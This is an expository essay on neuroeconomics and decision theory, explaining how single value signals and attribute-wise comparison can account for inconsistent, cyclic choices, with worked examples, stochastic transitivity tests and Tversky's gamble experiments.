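# One value signal or attribute-by-attribute comparison: how the brain chooses and why choices are inconsistent

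## Choice, value and cycles: the basic ideas

Value-based choice means choosing one thing over another, such as a flat, a meal or a job candidate, because of what it is worth to the chooser. Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists all study it, and for about 25 years some of them have worked together under the name neuroeconomics. One puzzle is that people and animals do not always choose consistently. Someone may take A over B, B over C, and then C over A. On one account, the brain gives every option a single value, and the inconsistency comes from noise in that value or in the step that turns it into a choice. On a rival account, the brain compares options one feature at a time, so how well an option does depends on the alternatives.

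### Two ways to choose between job applicants

An example from the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) shows both procedures. An employer hires on intelligence and experience, which are the *attributes*, the dimensions on which the options differ. Suppose Ann has an IQ of 106 and six years' experience, while Bea has an IQ of 109 and four years.

The employer could work out a total for each applicant, which is called *option-wise valuation*. If each IQ point above 100 counts for one and each year of experience counts for two, Ann scores 6 + 12 = 18, Bea scores 9 + 8 = 17, and Ann gets the job. These totals are *subjective values*, single numbers for how much each option is worth to this particular chooser. An employer who cared less about experience would get different totals from the same two CVs.

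Or the employer could compare the CVs one attribute at a time. Bea's IQ is three points higher, but IQ scores are not perfectly reliable, and this employer ignores any gap of three points or less. The two therefore tie on intelligence, and Ann gets the job again because she has more experience. This method is called *attribute-wise comparison*, and it doesn't require the employer to work out a total for either candidate.

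Tversky suspected that the way information is presented influences which of the two procedures people use. If each candidate gives a speech covering all the issues, voters can form an overall view of each candidate. If the campaign takes the issues one by one, voters are more likely to compare the candidates issue by issue.

The two procedures can agree. If the employer had simply subtracted line by line with the same weights, Bea would have gained 3 on intelligence and lost 4 on experience. She would have been 1 behind, the same as the gap between the totals of 17 and 18. Plain subtraction attribute by attribute always gives the same answer as comparing totals, so the choices alone could not show which procedure the employer had used. The threshold can change the answer because it discards small gaps and keeps large ones. Adding a third applicant, Cal, shows how.

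| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 106 | 6 | 18 |
| Bea | 109 | 4 | 17 |
| Cal | 112 | 2 | 16 |

An employer who goes by totals ranks them Ann, Bea, Cal and follows that ranking when choosing from any pair. The employer with the threshold picks Ann over Bea and Bea over Cal, because the IQ gap in each pair is only three points. But the gap between Ann and Cal is six points, so this employer decides by intelligence and picks Cal.

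That is a *choice cycle*. It breaks *transitivity*, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The cycle arose because the employer applied one rule three times, not because of a slip, and Tversky thought that rule reasonable when the most important measurement is unreliable.

### Why economists want a consistent ranking

A utility function assigns a number to every option so that, of any two options, the one the person prefers has the higher number. No such function exists for the employer with the threshold, because Ann's number would have to be higher than Bea's, Bea's higher than Cal's, and Cal's higher than Ann's. But if a person can rank any two options, and the rankings are transitive, a utility function always exists for any finite set of options. Nurmi points out in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* that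 whichever option a person takes inside a cycle, the person prefers another, and so cannot be maximising anything.

Cycles can also cost money. In *Efficiently irrational* (2022), the neuroscientist Paul Glimcher imagines someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, and pears to apples. Holding a pear, this person should be willing to pay a cent to swap it for an orange, another cent to swap the orange for an apple, and a third to get the pear back. They would then have the same pear and three cents less, though this depends on their making every trade and never noticing the loss. When economists call such a person irrational, they mean only this kind of inconsistency. Someone who steadily prefers drugs to food, and buys accordingly, is rational in their sense.

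### From Bernoulli to neuroeconomics

The idea that people value unlike things on one personal scale is much older than brain imaging. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli attacked the accepted way of pricing a gamble, which was to multiply each prize by its probability and add the results. His memoir, translated into English in 1954 as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, describes a very poor man who holds a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 ducats or nothing. The accepted rule prices the ticket at 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the poor man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish to refuse to buy it at that price. He wrote that the price of a thing is the same for everybody, but its utility depends on the circumstances of the person making the estimate.

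Bernoulli then proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, so utility grows with the logarithm of wealth. Under that rule, the ticket is worth about 1,320 ducats to someone who owns 100 and about 9,540 to someone who owns 100,000.

Bernoulli also counted as "goods" anything that could satisfy a want of any sort, including a beggar's talent for begging. A beggar who makes ten ducats a year is unlikely to give up begging for fifty. If he would accept a hundred and no less, Bernoulli reasoned, then he owns something worth a hundred ducats. Bernoulli was measuring the talent's value by the trade the man would accept.

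Two centuries later, economists turned this into a method. In the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson began in the 1930s, economists infer a person's ranking of the options from their choices, without claiming anything about what goes on in their head. According to Glimcher, Samuelson showed that someone who strictly prefers apples to oranges and also oranges to apples cannot be maximising any quantity. Hendrik Houthakker then proved something like the converse, that anyone whose choices are transitive and who never treats more of a good thing as worse than less of it can always be described as maximising something.

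In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (*Econometrica*, 1954), Kenneth May argued that people's preferences are not transitive in many economic situations. Because utility theory requires transitivity, he concluded that it cannot fit their actual preferences in those situations, even approximately.

Houthakker's result lets economists treat a chooser *as if* an internal quantity were going up and down, but it doesn't show that such a quantity exists. The numbers only have to put the options in the right order, so 3, 2, 1 works as well as 300, 2, 1. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, separates utility in this sense, a summary of a person's preferences, from value as a mechanism, a quantity in the brain that produces those preferences. A person could choose with perfect consistency by consulting a memorised list,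 without any value signal. A brain that does compute values could still choose inconsistently if the values shift with attention or vary with noise. So a cycle rules out a utility function, but it does not by itself rule out a value signal.

Neuroeconomists made a stronger claim about mechanism, the *common currency* hypothesis that the brain puts different kinds of goods on one scale of subjective value and compares them there. Researchers have never settled what the scale measures. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, lists pleasure and pain, biological fitness, reward and several incompatible versions of utility among the serious proposals.

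Montague and Berns (2002), in *Neural Economics and the Biological Substrates of Valuation*, argued for a common currency from the choices animals face every day. An animal may have to decide whether to chase new prey or keep eating its last kill, or whether to stay at the pond or look for food. Food, water and danger do not come in the same units, so on this view an animal choosing among them must convert them into some internal currency.

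Sripada calls this the "How else?" argument. It has force partly because a single scale requires less storage and updating. An animal that deals with 100 kinds of thing needs 100 values on one scale, but it would need 4,950 rules if it stored one for every pair. When the animal gets thirsty, it can raise the single value for water instead of revising 99 rules.

A common scale would be useful, but the argument doesn't establish that animals have one. A chooser can also do without one. A flat-hunter can take the flat with the best location and ignore its other attributes, or strike out every flat above a certain rent, then every flat without a second bedroom, and so on until one is left. Hayden (2025), in *Compare first, evaluate later*, points out that shortcuts like these often pick almost as well as a full calculation, with much less effort. He concedes, though, that a chooser who compares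 first still has to weigh a win on rent against a loss on location, which are in different units. He describes the step that does this as not yet identified. Tversky's employer avoided the problem by letting a single attribute settle each choice.

The term "common currency" can be used broadly or narrowly. Sripada would say that even an employer who compares candidates attribute by attribute and adds up the weighted differences is using a common currency, because points for IQ and points for experience must be on one scale before they can be added. In this broad sense, attribute-wise comparison and a common currency are compatible. The narrower claim, which brain experiments can test more easily, is that the brain forms one total per option *before* it compares them.

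By the early 2000s laboratories had begun to report brain activity that looked like a value signal. Glimcher and Rustichini reviewed these findings in *Neuroeconomics* (2004). In one experiment, Michael Platt and Glimcher showed monkeys two spots of light, one of which would bring fruit juice. They varied the chance that each spot would bring juice, or the amount of juice, and found neurons in the parietal cortex whose firing changed with both.

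In another experiment, Hans Breiter and colleagues scanned people who were about to play one of three lotteries. Each lottery gave a one-in-three chance of winning nothing. Zero was the worst outcome in the best lottery, where the others were $10 and $2.50, and the best outcome in the worst lottery, where the others were losses of $1.50 and $6. Activity in a small region near the amygdala followed how desirable each lottery was, including whether zero was a good or bad result. Glimcher and Rustichini concluded that desirability was no longer purely theoretical but a neural signal that scientists could measure. However, neither experiment made a monkey or a person choose between juice and something very different, which is the kind of comparison a common currency is for.

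### Where researchers look, and with what

Most of the argument since then concerns two neighbouring areas on the underside of the frontal lobe. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) is the surface just above the eyes. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower middle part of the lobe, where the two halves of the brain face each other. The border between them is so loosely defined that many authors write "vmPFC/OFC". Two other areas that come up often are the ventral striatum, which lies deep in the brain and receives dopamine from the midbrain, and the posterior parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the head, where Platt and Glimcher recorded.

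Human imaging studies most often find value signals in vmPFC, while most single-neuron recordings of value come from monkey OFC. When the two kinds of evidence disagree, the cause may therefore be a difference in species, brain area or method, and it can be hard to know which.

Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen (the BOLD signal) as a proxy for neural activity. It can show that a region becomes more active as value rises, but not what any one cell is doing. An electrode next to a neuron can show whether that cell's firing varies with the value of an option, one of its attributes, or the difference between two options, though only for the cells the experimenter samples. Lesion studies examine choice after damage to an area. They can show whether normal choice depends on that area, but reveal much less about what the area computed.

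### Three open questions

Good evidence for a single value signal would be brain activity that follows an option's total worth, whatever the option consists of, and that appears before the options are compared. Some researchers doubt that the brain represents value at all.

Someone who values apples only slightly more than oranges will sometimes take the orange if those values fluctuate from moment to moment. Glimcher calls this random inconsistency and distinguishes it from structured inconsistency, which goes in the same direction each time. The fluctuation might be in the value signal or in the *readout*, the step that turns the signal into a choice. Alternatively, there may be little or no fluctuation, and the comparison itself may produce a cycle, as the employer's did. A single odd choice is not enough to distinguish these explanations, and the formal tests of transitivity all require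 the same pairs to be presented many times.

A chooser might contain several *evaluators*, processes that each rank the options by their own standard. Combining their rankings by majority can produce a cycle even when each ranking is transitive. Nurmi gives an example in which someone ranks three universities, from best to worst, as A, B, C on research, B, C, A on teaching, and C, A, B on impact outside the university. A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Nurmi credits the point to May.

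A cycle of choices does not show that the brain contains several competing evaluators. One evaluator could apply all three criteria, and the employer in Tversky's example produced a cycle with a single rule. Glimcher argues that neuroscientists looking for rival modules have repeatedly found a single representation of value. In 2004, however, he and Rustichini suggested that expected utility theory may fail because choosers use more than one evaluative mechanism.

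## What each account predicts about inconsistent choices

Tversky's employer breaks transitivity in the same place every time because the rule never varies. Most choosers are less consistent. Someone offered the same two snacks twenty times may take the first thirteen times and the second seven times. Researchers therefore work with choice rates, and write p(A over B) for the share of choices between A and B in which the chooser takes A. Each account limits what these rates can be, and some accounts can't produce cycles that are too regular or too steep.

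### One value per option, plus noise

Suppose each option has one fixed value, and whenever a pair comes up the chooser takes a noisy reading of both values and picks the higher. Ann, Bea and Cal had totals of 18, 17 and 16. If the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and the difference between any two readings has a standard deviation of 2, the employer picks Ann over Bea 69% of the time, Bea over Cal 69% of the time, and Ann over Cal 84% of the time. An employer who decides each pair once will produce a cycle about 16% of the time, with about half of those cycles running in each direction. Someone who tosses a coin for every pair will produce a cycle 25% of the time.

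A single noisy value signal would produce an occasional cycle, and counting cycles is a poor way to measure inconsistency. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, show the problem with counting cycles using a strict ranking of 102 options. Reversing the preference between two options that are two places apart creates one cycle. Reversing the preference between the top and bottom options creates 100, although this also departs from the ranking in only one pair.

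If noise is symmetrical, so that readings are as likely to be too high as too low, the chooser still takes the option with the higher value more than half the time. The majority choices therefore follow the ranking of the values, which gives a rule called *weak stochastic transitivity*: if the chooser takes A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then the chooser takes A over C at least half the time. Tversky used this rule to separate cycles from inconsistency caused by noise alone.

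The symmetry of the noise matters because lopsided noise could produce a mild cycle, in which A is chosen over B more often than not, B over C, and C over A, without any comparison of attributes. For example, suppose one die has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, a second has 1, 6 and 8, and a third has 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. All three dice average 5, but the first beats the second in five rolls out of nine, the second beats the third equally often, and the third beats the first equally often. Most models of choice rule out such cycles by assuming normal noise.

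If the noise is also the same size for every option, the rates must satisfy a stricter rule called *strong stochastic transitivity*, which requires p(A over C) to be at least as high as the larger of p(A over B) and p(B over C). This is because the gap in value between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so it must be at least as easy to detect as either. The employer's choices above satisfy this rule, since 84% is more than 69%.

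The noise can also differ from one applicant to the next. The employer has worked with Ann and Bea, so the noise in their totals has a standard deviation of only 0.5, but knows Cal only from a sketchy CV, so the noise in Cal's total has a standard deviation of 3. Ann then beats Bea 92% of the time, Bea beats Cal 63% of the time, and Ann beats Cal 74% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires Ann to beat Cal at least 92% of the time, so the employer's choices violate it even though the employer holds one value for each applicant.

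People break the strong rule even when one answer is clearly correct. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) cites an experiment by Tversky and J. Edward Russo, who asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others of equal area. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle of similar shape but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. Because they split 50–50 between the two equal rectangles, the strong rule requires at least 85% in both comparisons. The inmates broke the rule because they found some shapes harder to compare, not because they ranked the areas in a cycle.

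He and Natenzon also show a limit on the inconsistency that unequal noise can produce. With normal noise, a choice rate depends on the gap between two values divided by the standard deviation of that gap. The A–C gap is the sum of the A–B and B–C gaps, and the standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations. The ratio for A and C therefore can't fall below the smaller of the other two ratios. The result is *moderate transitivity*, which means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, p(A over C) must exceed the smaller of those two rates, unless all three are equal. The rectangle choices satisfy this condition because 67% is more than 50%.

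Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 60% of the time violates moderate transitivity but satisfies weak transitivity. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) uses these rates as an example of a chooser who has one ranking but finds A and C especially hard to compare. Normal noise attached to each option cannot produce this pattern, even if some options are noisier than others, so the difficulty must depend on the pair being compared.

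### A value that depends on what else is on offer

The models so far leave each option's average value the same whatever the alternative. Many neuroscientists think the brain rescales values to suit the choice at hand by *divisive normalization*, in which, as *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior* describes it, the brain divides a neuron's response by the summed activity of a large pool of other neurons. Louie and Glimcher (2019) call it a canonical computation, because it turns up in attention and in the combining of different senses as well as in decision-making. For a choice between A and B, a simple version is:

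response to A = K × value of A ÷ (s + value of A + value of B)

K sets the scale of the response, and the constant s limits it when all the values are small. The response to B has the same denominator, with the value of B as the numerator.

With K at 100 and s at 10, options worth 30 and 20 produce responses of 50 and 33 when offered together. Options worth 20 and 10 produce 50 and 25, and options worth 30 and 10 produce 60 and 20. The response to the option worth 20 is therefore 33 when the alternative is worth 30, and 50 when the alternative is worth 10. This is *comparative coding*, neural activity that reflects an option's value relative to the alternative. The better option still has the larger response in every pair because both values are divided by the same positive number, so the majority choices remain transitive.

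Strong stochastic transitivity also survives if noise of a fixed size enters after the division. The gaps between the responses are 17, 25 and 40, with the widest for the pair furthest apart in value, and the order is the same for any positive values. A change in a neuron's response to an apple depending on the fruit beside it therefore does not by itself explain cycles. To produce cycles, the rescaling would have to treat the two options in a pair differently. *Normalization of Consumer Valuations* makes the related point that if values could depend on the alternatives in any way, someone could construct a series of choices that exposed a cycle.

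Rescaling affects how often a chooser makes mistakes. When an option worth 15 is added to the pair worth 30 and 20, the denominator rises from 60 to 75, and the gap between the responses to the two best options shrinks from 17 to 13. If the noise enters after the division, it exceeds this smaller gap more often. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* reports a simulation in which the two better options were also harder to tell apart when the third was more valuable.

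If the noise enters before the division, dividing shrinks the noise along with the gap, so a larger denominator does not make choices less accurate. *Distractor effects in decision making are related to the individual's style* describes how a third option might even help. When value readings are noisy, the third option's reading will sometimes be higher than that of the weaker of the other two, and it may then be especially clear that the better option is better. *Early versus late noise differentially enhances or degrades context-dependent choice* (Shen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the two kinds of noise enhances such choices and the other degrades them. Where the noise enters therefore affects the error rate when options are added, though neither kind of noise makes a shared denominator produce regular cycles.

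### Comparing one attribute at a time

An employer who subtracts line by line always agrees with one who compares totals, so the order of operations does not produce cycles either. To put this in general form, let w₁ and w₂ be the weights on intelligence and experience, and write a₁, a₂ for one applicant's scores and b₁, b₂ for the other's. Then:

w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂) − (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂)

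The two sides are equal for any scores and any number of attributes. If the two employers are equally noisy, their choice rates will also match.

To get a cycle, the chooser must treat differences of different sizes unevenly. Tversky's *additive difference model* allows for this. The chooser takes A over B when:

f₁[u₁(a₁) − u₁(b₁)] + f₂[u₂(a₂) − u₂(b₂)] > 0

The functions u₁ and u₂ turn each score into a subjective value for that attribute. The functions f₁ and f₂ determine how much a difference of a given size counts. Each f must rise as the difference grows and give an advantage and an equal disadvantage the same weight with opposite signs. If f₁ and f₂ are both straight lines, the model reduces to the comparison of totals above.

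Three gambles illustrate the case where an advantage on one attribute does not grow in proportion to the difference. *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* (Kalenscher, Tobler and colleagues, 2010) used them in a brain-imaging experiment. Gamble A offers a 0.29 chance of $500, B a 0.32 chance of $475, and C a 0.35 chance of $450. Each step from A to C gives up $25 of prize for 0.03 of probability. Suppose the richer gamble's advantage on prize counts for d, the number of steps between the two gambles, and the safer gamble's advantage on probability counts for 0.6 × d².

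| Pair | Steps apart | Richer gamble's advantage | Safer gamble's advantage | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | A |
| B or C | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | B |
| A or C | 2 | 2 | 2.4 | C |

The chooser takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. A small difference in probability hardly matters to them, but a difference twice as big matters four times as much. If d replaces d², the safer gamble's advantage over two steps falls to 1.2, so A beats C and the cycle disappears.

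Squaring both advantages would also remove the cycle, since the richer gamble would then win by 4 to 2.4 over two steps. Tversky proved that, with two attributes, the model always gives transitive choices if f₁ and f₂ are the same apart from a change of units, and that otherwise some set of options produces a cycle. With three or more attributes, every f has to be a straight line for choices always to be transitive, and a single curved one guarantees that some set of options produces a cycle. Tversky warned that an experimenter who did not know the shape of the curves might struggle to find such a set.

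The employer who ignores small IQ gaps is an extreme case, in which f stays at zero up to a threshold. But the gambler in the table considers every difference in prize and probability, yet still chooses in a cycle, so a cycle alone doesn't show that the chooser took a shortcut or attended to only one attribute.

Divisive normalization can produce cycles if the brain applies it to each attribute separately. A chooser might divide the difference between two options on each attribute by the sum of their scores on it, then add up the results. If option A scores 3, 2 and 1 on three attributes, B scores 2, 1 and 3, and C scores 1, 3 and 2, then A beats B by 1/5 + 1/3 − 2/4 = 1/30. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin, even though each option's scores add up to 6. With two equally weighted attributes, this rule never cycles, because the option whose scores have the larger product always wins.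 Whether normalization leaves choices transitive can thus depend on whether the brain divides before or after it combines the attributes.

Other models predict cycles for different reasons. In regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed in the 1980s, a person compares what each gamble would pay with what the other would have paid in the same circumstances and gives large regrets extra weight, so a gamble's appeal depends on the alternative. In selective integration, which the psychologist Konstantinos Tsetsos and colleagues developed, a person considers one attribute at a time and gives less weight to the value of the option that is worse on it, which distorts the options' totals differently for each pair.

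Tversky also showed that if a noisy chooser's probability of picking an option depends only on its summed advantage, and there are three or more attributes, then a chooser who satisfies weak stochastic transitivity must also satisfy the strong form. But people frequently break the strong rule and only rarely the weak or moderate ones, according to a 1992 review quoted by He and Natenzon. This counts against that simple form of the model. A model that gives each option a value, with unequal noise, predicts the observed pattern.

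Attribute-wise comparison can accommodate it if the noise varies from pair to pair, and a chooser may well have such noise and also treat differences nonlinearly. Mezzadri and Woodford compared the two as sources of error in a task that did not involve subjective preferences. Value-dependent noise best described one group of participants, and nonlinear treatment of differences mattered more for another. Models with both predicted performance more accurately than models with either alone.

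### Several evaluators inside one chooser

A chooser might instead contain several evaluators, each with a perfectly transitive ranking. What happens then depends on how they share control.

Choices can look intransitive when a person switches between transitive rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a student, Jim, whose advisor meets him three times a week. When offered each pair of places 30 times, she chooses the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. Jim thinks she is irrational, but she teaches in a different building on each of the three days and always picks the nearer place. On Mondays her ranking is alumni center, library, coffee shop. On Wednesdays it is library, coffee shop, alumni center, and on Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni center, library. Each ranking is transitive,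 but her combined choices violate weak stochastic transitivity because her majority preferences form a cycle.

A model in which every choice follows some transitive ranking, drawn at random from several, is a *mixture of orderings*. Such a model has a limit of its own. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C must put A above C. If the chooser's ranking puts A above B 90% of the time, and B above C 90% of the time, then it must do both at least 80% of the time, because each can fail on at most 10% of occasions. So p(A over C) has to be at least 80%. In general:

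p(A over B) + p(B over C) − p(A over C) ≤ 1

The *triangle inequality* limits the choice rates that a mixture of rankings can produce. Given the rates at which someone picks A over B, B over C, and A over C, the first two minus the third can't exceed 1. Jim's advisor is exactly at this limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. His friend Bob's advisor looks much more sensible, with rates of 90%, 90% and 70%, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so no mixture of rankings can produce those rates. The limit exists because a ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A). The rates for those steps therefore can't average more than two-thirds, whichever rankings are used and however often.

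A cycle steeper than that rules out rankings taking turns only if the choice of ranking doesn't depend on the pair on offer. Mixture models assume this, because they give each ranking the same odds of being used for every pair. If the advisor always used the Monday ranking to choose between the alumni center and the library, the Wednesday ranking for the library and the coffee shop, and the Friday ranking for the coffee shop and the alumni center, the choices would form a cycle every time. A brain that used one evaluator for large differences and another for small ones could do the same.

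A pattern that fits a mixture also doesn't show that there are several evaluators. Jim's advisor applied a single standard, distance from where she was standing, and only her position changed. Choices based on one noisy value signal also form a mixture, because the noisy values would put all the options in some order on each occasion. Testing the triangle inequality therefore can't distinguish noise in a single value signal from several evaluators taking turns. Testing weak stochastic transitivity sometimes can, because rotating evaluators can violate it but symmetrical noise can't. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, describe two ways in which a transitive chooser could waver. Preferences may shift while the responses follow them without error, or one preference may stay fixed while the responses contain errors.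 They suggest that researchers look for a different neural signature for each.

The same ambiguity arises when researchers pool choices from different people. In a snack experiment that Si discusses, participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. One person whose choices were equally noisy for every pair could not produce this pattern, because the last figure should be at least 84%. But suppose 58% of people rank the snacks KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks; 23% rank them Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's; 16% rank them Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat; and 3% rank them KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's. If each person always follows their own ranking, the totals match all three figures. Si found that differences between people explained these data, and data from an experiment on judging how similar images are, better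 than difficulty in comparing particular pairs. Pooled choices are therefore weak evidence about any one brain, and a study of cycles needs many repeated choices from each person.

A majority vote of all the evaluators could also decide each pair. Nurmi's three criteria for ranking universities, combined this way, produced a cycle of two-to-one majorities. Such a vote has no randomness, so the chooser makes the same cyclic choices every time, and the three rates are 100%, 100% and 0%. The left side of the triangle inequality is then 2, its maximum.

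A majority vote among evaluators is formally equivalent to a majority count over attributes. If three evaluators each care about one criterion, their vote picks the same university as a single evaluator that counts the criteria on which each university is ahead. Telling the two apart therefore requires evidence other than choices.

The voting produces cycles because it discards how strongly each evaluator prefers one option to another. If the three evaluators put their preferences on a common scale and the chooser added them up, each option would have a total, and the choices would be transitive. This is the linear identity again, with evaluators in place of attributes. A chooser can therefore have several evaluators and still make perfectly consistent choices.

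### What the tests can separate

Neither the weak rule nor the triangle inequality implies the other. Jim's advisor breaks the weak rule but satisfies the triangle inequality, while Bob's satisfies the weak rule but breaks the triangle inequality. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* also states that the two are independent when it describes them as tests for language models. Moderate transitivity implies both, since the sum in the triangle inequality cannot exceed 1 when p(A over C) is above the smaller of the other two rates.

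Noise in choices can hide the process that a test is meant to detect. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified additive difference model for gambles like the three above. In this model, the richer gamble's overall advantage changes linearly with the number of steps between the gambles, and the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, converts that advantage into a choice rate. Depending on its settings, the model breaks the weak rule, the triangle inequality, both or neither.

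The gambles in the table show how a chooser who follows one cyclic rule can still satisfy the triangle inequality. The richer gamble's advantage was 0.4 between gambles one step apart and −0.4 between gambles two steps apart. If the chooser is sensitive to these differences (they are multiplied by 5 before the logistic curve is applied), the rates are 88% for A over B, 88% for B over C and 12% for A over C, which break both rules. If the chooser is less sensitive (the differences are multiplied by 1), the rates are 60%, 60% and 40%. These still break the weak rule, but they satisfy the triangle inequality, because 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, which is below the limit of 1. Someone who tested only the triangle inequality would conclude that this chooser might be switching between transitive rankings, when the chooser actually uses the same cyclic rule for every choice.

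The triangle inequality can also fail without a cycle. If the weight on probability drops from 0.6 to 0.45 and the multiplier stays at 5, the rates become 94%, 94% and 73%. A still beats C, so there is no cycle, but the sum in the triangle inequality is 1.15, above the limit of 1. The test therefore detects attribute-wise comparison in a chooser whose majority choices are transitive.

Violating the triangle inequality is therefore stronger evidence against transitive preferences than satisfying it is for them. Regenwetter and colleagues prefer this test to the weak rule, and argue that breaking the weak rule does not show that preferences are intransitive, for the reason Jim's advisor illustrates. They concede that a mixture of intransitive rules might fit the same data as a mixture of transitive ones. For up to five options, satisfying the triangle inequality for every trio guarantees that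 some mixture of rankings fits the choice rates. With six or more options, satisfying it is still necessary but no longer enough.

Experimenters also have to estimate the true rates from a limited number of choices. A person who is indifferent among three options and tosses a coin each time will show a cycle of majorities in about a quarter of experiments, and adding repetitions does not reduce that share. Someone whose true rates were two-thirds, two-thirds and one-third, exactly at the triangle limit, would appear to exceed that limit nearly half the time with 20 offers of each pair. Ordinary significance tests are inaccurate at such limits, so Regenwetter and colleagues used a method designed for them. In their simulations with five options and 20 offers of each pair, the method rejected the mixture for 76.6% of 1,000 sets of rates that no mixture of rankings could produce.

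The table shows the limits on the true rates, before sampling error. The limits in the first three rows and the fifth assume normal noise, and those for evaluators taking turns assume that the turns do not depend on the pair.

| How the chooser works | Weak stochastic transitivity | Strong stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed value per option, equal noise | Holds | Holds | Holds |
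| One fixed value per option, noise differs by option | Holds | Can fail | Holds |
| Values divided by a shared total, equal noise afterwards | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| One ranking, but some pairs are harder to compare | Holds | Can fail | Can fail |
| Attribute by attribute, straight-line weights, equal noise | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Attribute by attribute, curved weights | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
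| Several transitive evaluators taking turns | Can fail | Can fail | Holds |
| Several transitive evaluators voting on each pair | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

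## Behavioural experiments: comparing whole options or single attributes

At least seven experiments before 1969 had tested weak stochastic transitivity, and none had found a significant violation. Tversky thought cycles would appear if the experimenter designed the options to produce them. He asked only whether he could produce reliable cycles and under what conditions, not whether people's preferences are transitive in general.

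### Tversky's gambles and applicants

Tversky used five gambles, ranging from A, a 7/24 chance of $5.00, and B, an 8/24 chance of $4.75, to E, an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each gamble had its own card, with the payoff in figures and the probability as the black part of a disc. People could see a 25-cent difference at once, but a difference of 1/24 in probability was hard to judge. Tversky expected some of them to ignore it and take the larger payoff when choosing between neighbouring gambles. The difference in probability between A and E is much easier to see, so he expected the same people to choose E over A. E also had the higher expected value ($1.83 against $1.46).

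Tversky tested eighteen Harvard students in a preliminary session and kept the eight whose choices roughly fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they made each choice 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to stop them remembering earlier answers. One student chose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 85%, C over D 80% and D over E 85%, but A over E only 15%. Six of the eight broke the weak rule, always in the predicted direction, and the violation was significant for five of them on Tversky's test. Another student described choosing by almost exactly the rule Tversky had imagined. When Tversky asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

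Because Tversky screened the students, the experiment can't show how common cycles are. The screening doesn't weaken the finding for any one student, since the 20 repetitions came afterwards. Cycles also depended on the spacing of the gambles. Tversky gave three sets of gambles to 36 other students. Thirteen met his screening criterion with the original set, six when he doubled the steps in probability, and eight when he cut the steps in payoff to 10 cents.

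In a second experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants whose profiles gave percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky told the students that ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Fifteen students tended to ignore small gaps in ability and choose the applicant with more ability when the gap was large. Tversky estimated the largest gap each of them ignored and built new sets of applicants around that threshold. In the next session, 31% of the trios of applicants produced a cycle. The threshold rule predicted 30%, and the best-fitting rates that obeyed the weak rule predicted 20%. One student saw the cycles and said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere," but later agreed that the threshold rule was a reasonable way to choose.

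### The statistical challenge

Tversky's significance test assumed a standard statistical distribution that does not apply when a hypothesis sets a limit, such as "at least half", and the data fall just outside it. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne redid the analysis in 1985 with the correct distribution, and only one of the violations remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years but fewer than 25 of the correction.

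Regenwetter and colleagues then applied the triangle inequality, which they prefer to the weak rule. The student who chose A over E only 15% of the time also chose A over C 70% of the time and C over E 60% of the time. This gives 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.15 = 1.15, above the limit of 1, and the student exceeded the limit in five other comparisons. But sampling error alone could produce a departure this large about a third of the time. Six of Tversky's eight students exceeded the limit at least once, but the departure was statistically significant for only one.

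They then repeated the experiment without screening anyone. Eighteen students at the University of Illinois chose between Tversky's gambles, with payoffs adjusted for inflation to between $22.40 and $28. They also chose between gambles with equal expected values, and between gambles for prizes such as 40 film rentals or four CDs. Each student saw each pair 20 times. Of the 54 sets of choices (three for each student), two significantly violated the triangle inequality, and both came from the same student. A test at the 5% level could produce that many by chance.

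Some older data fitted less well. Four of the 12 birds in a 2001 study by Waite significantly violated the triangle inequality. A 2005 Bayesian reanalysis of Tversky's data also favoured his conclusion over the alternatives it considered, though these did not include a mixture of transitive rankings.

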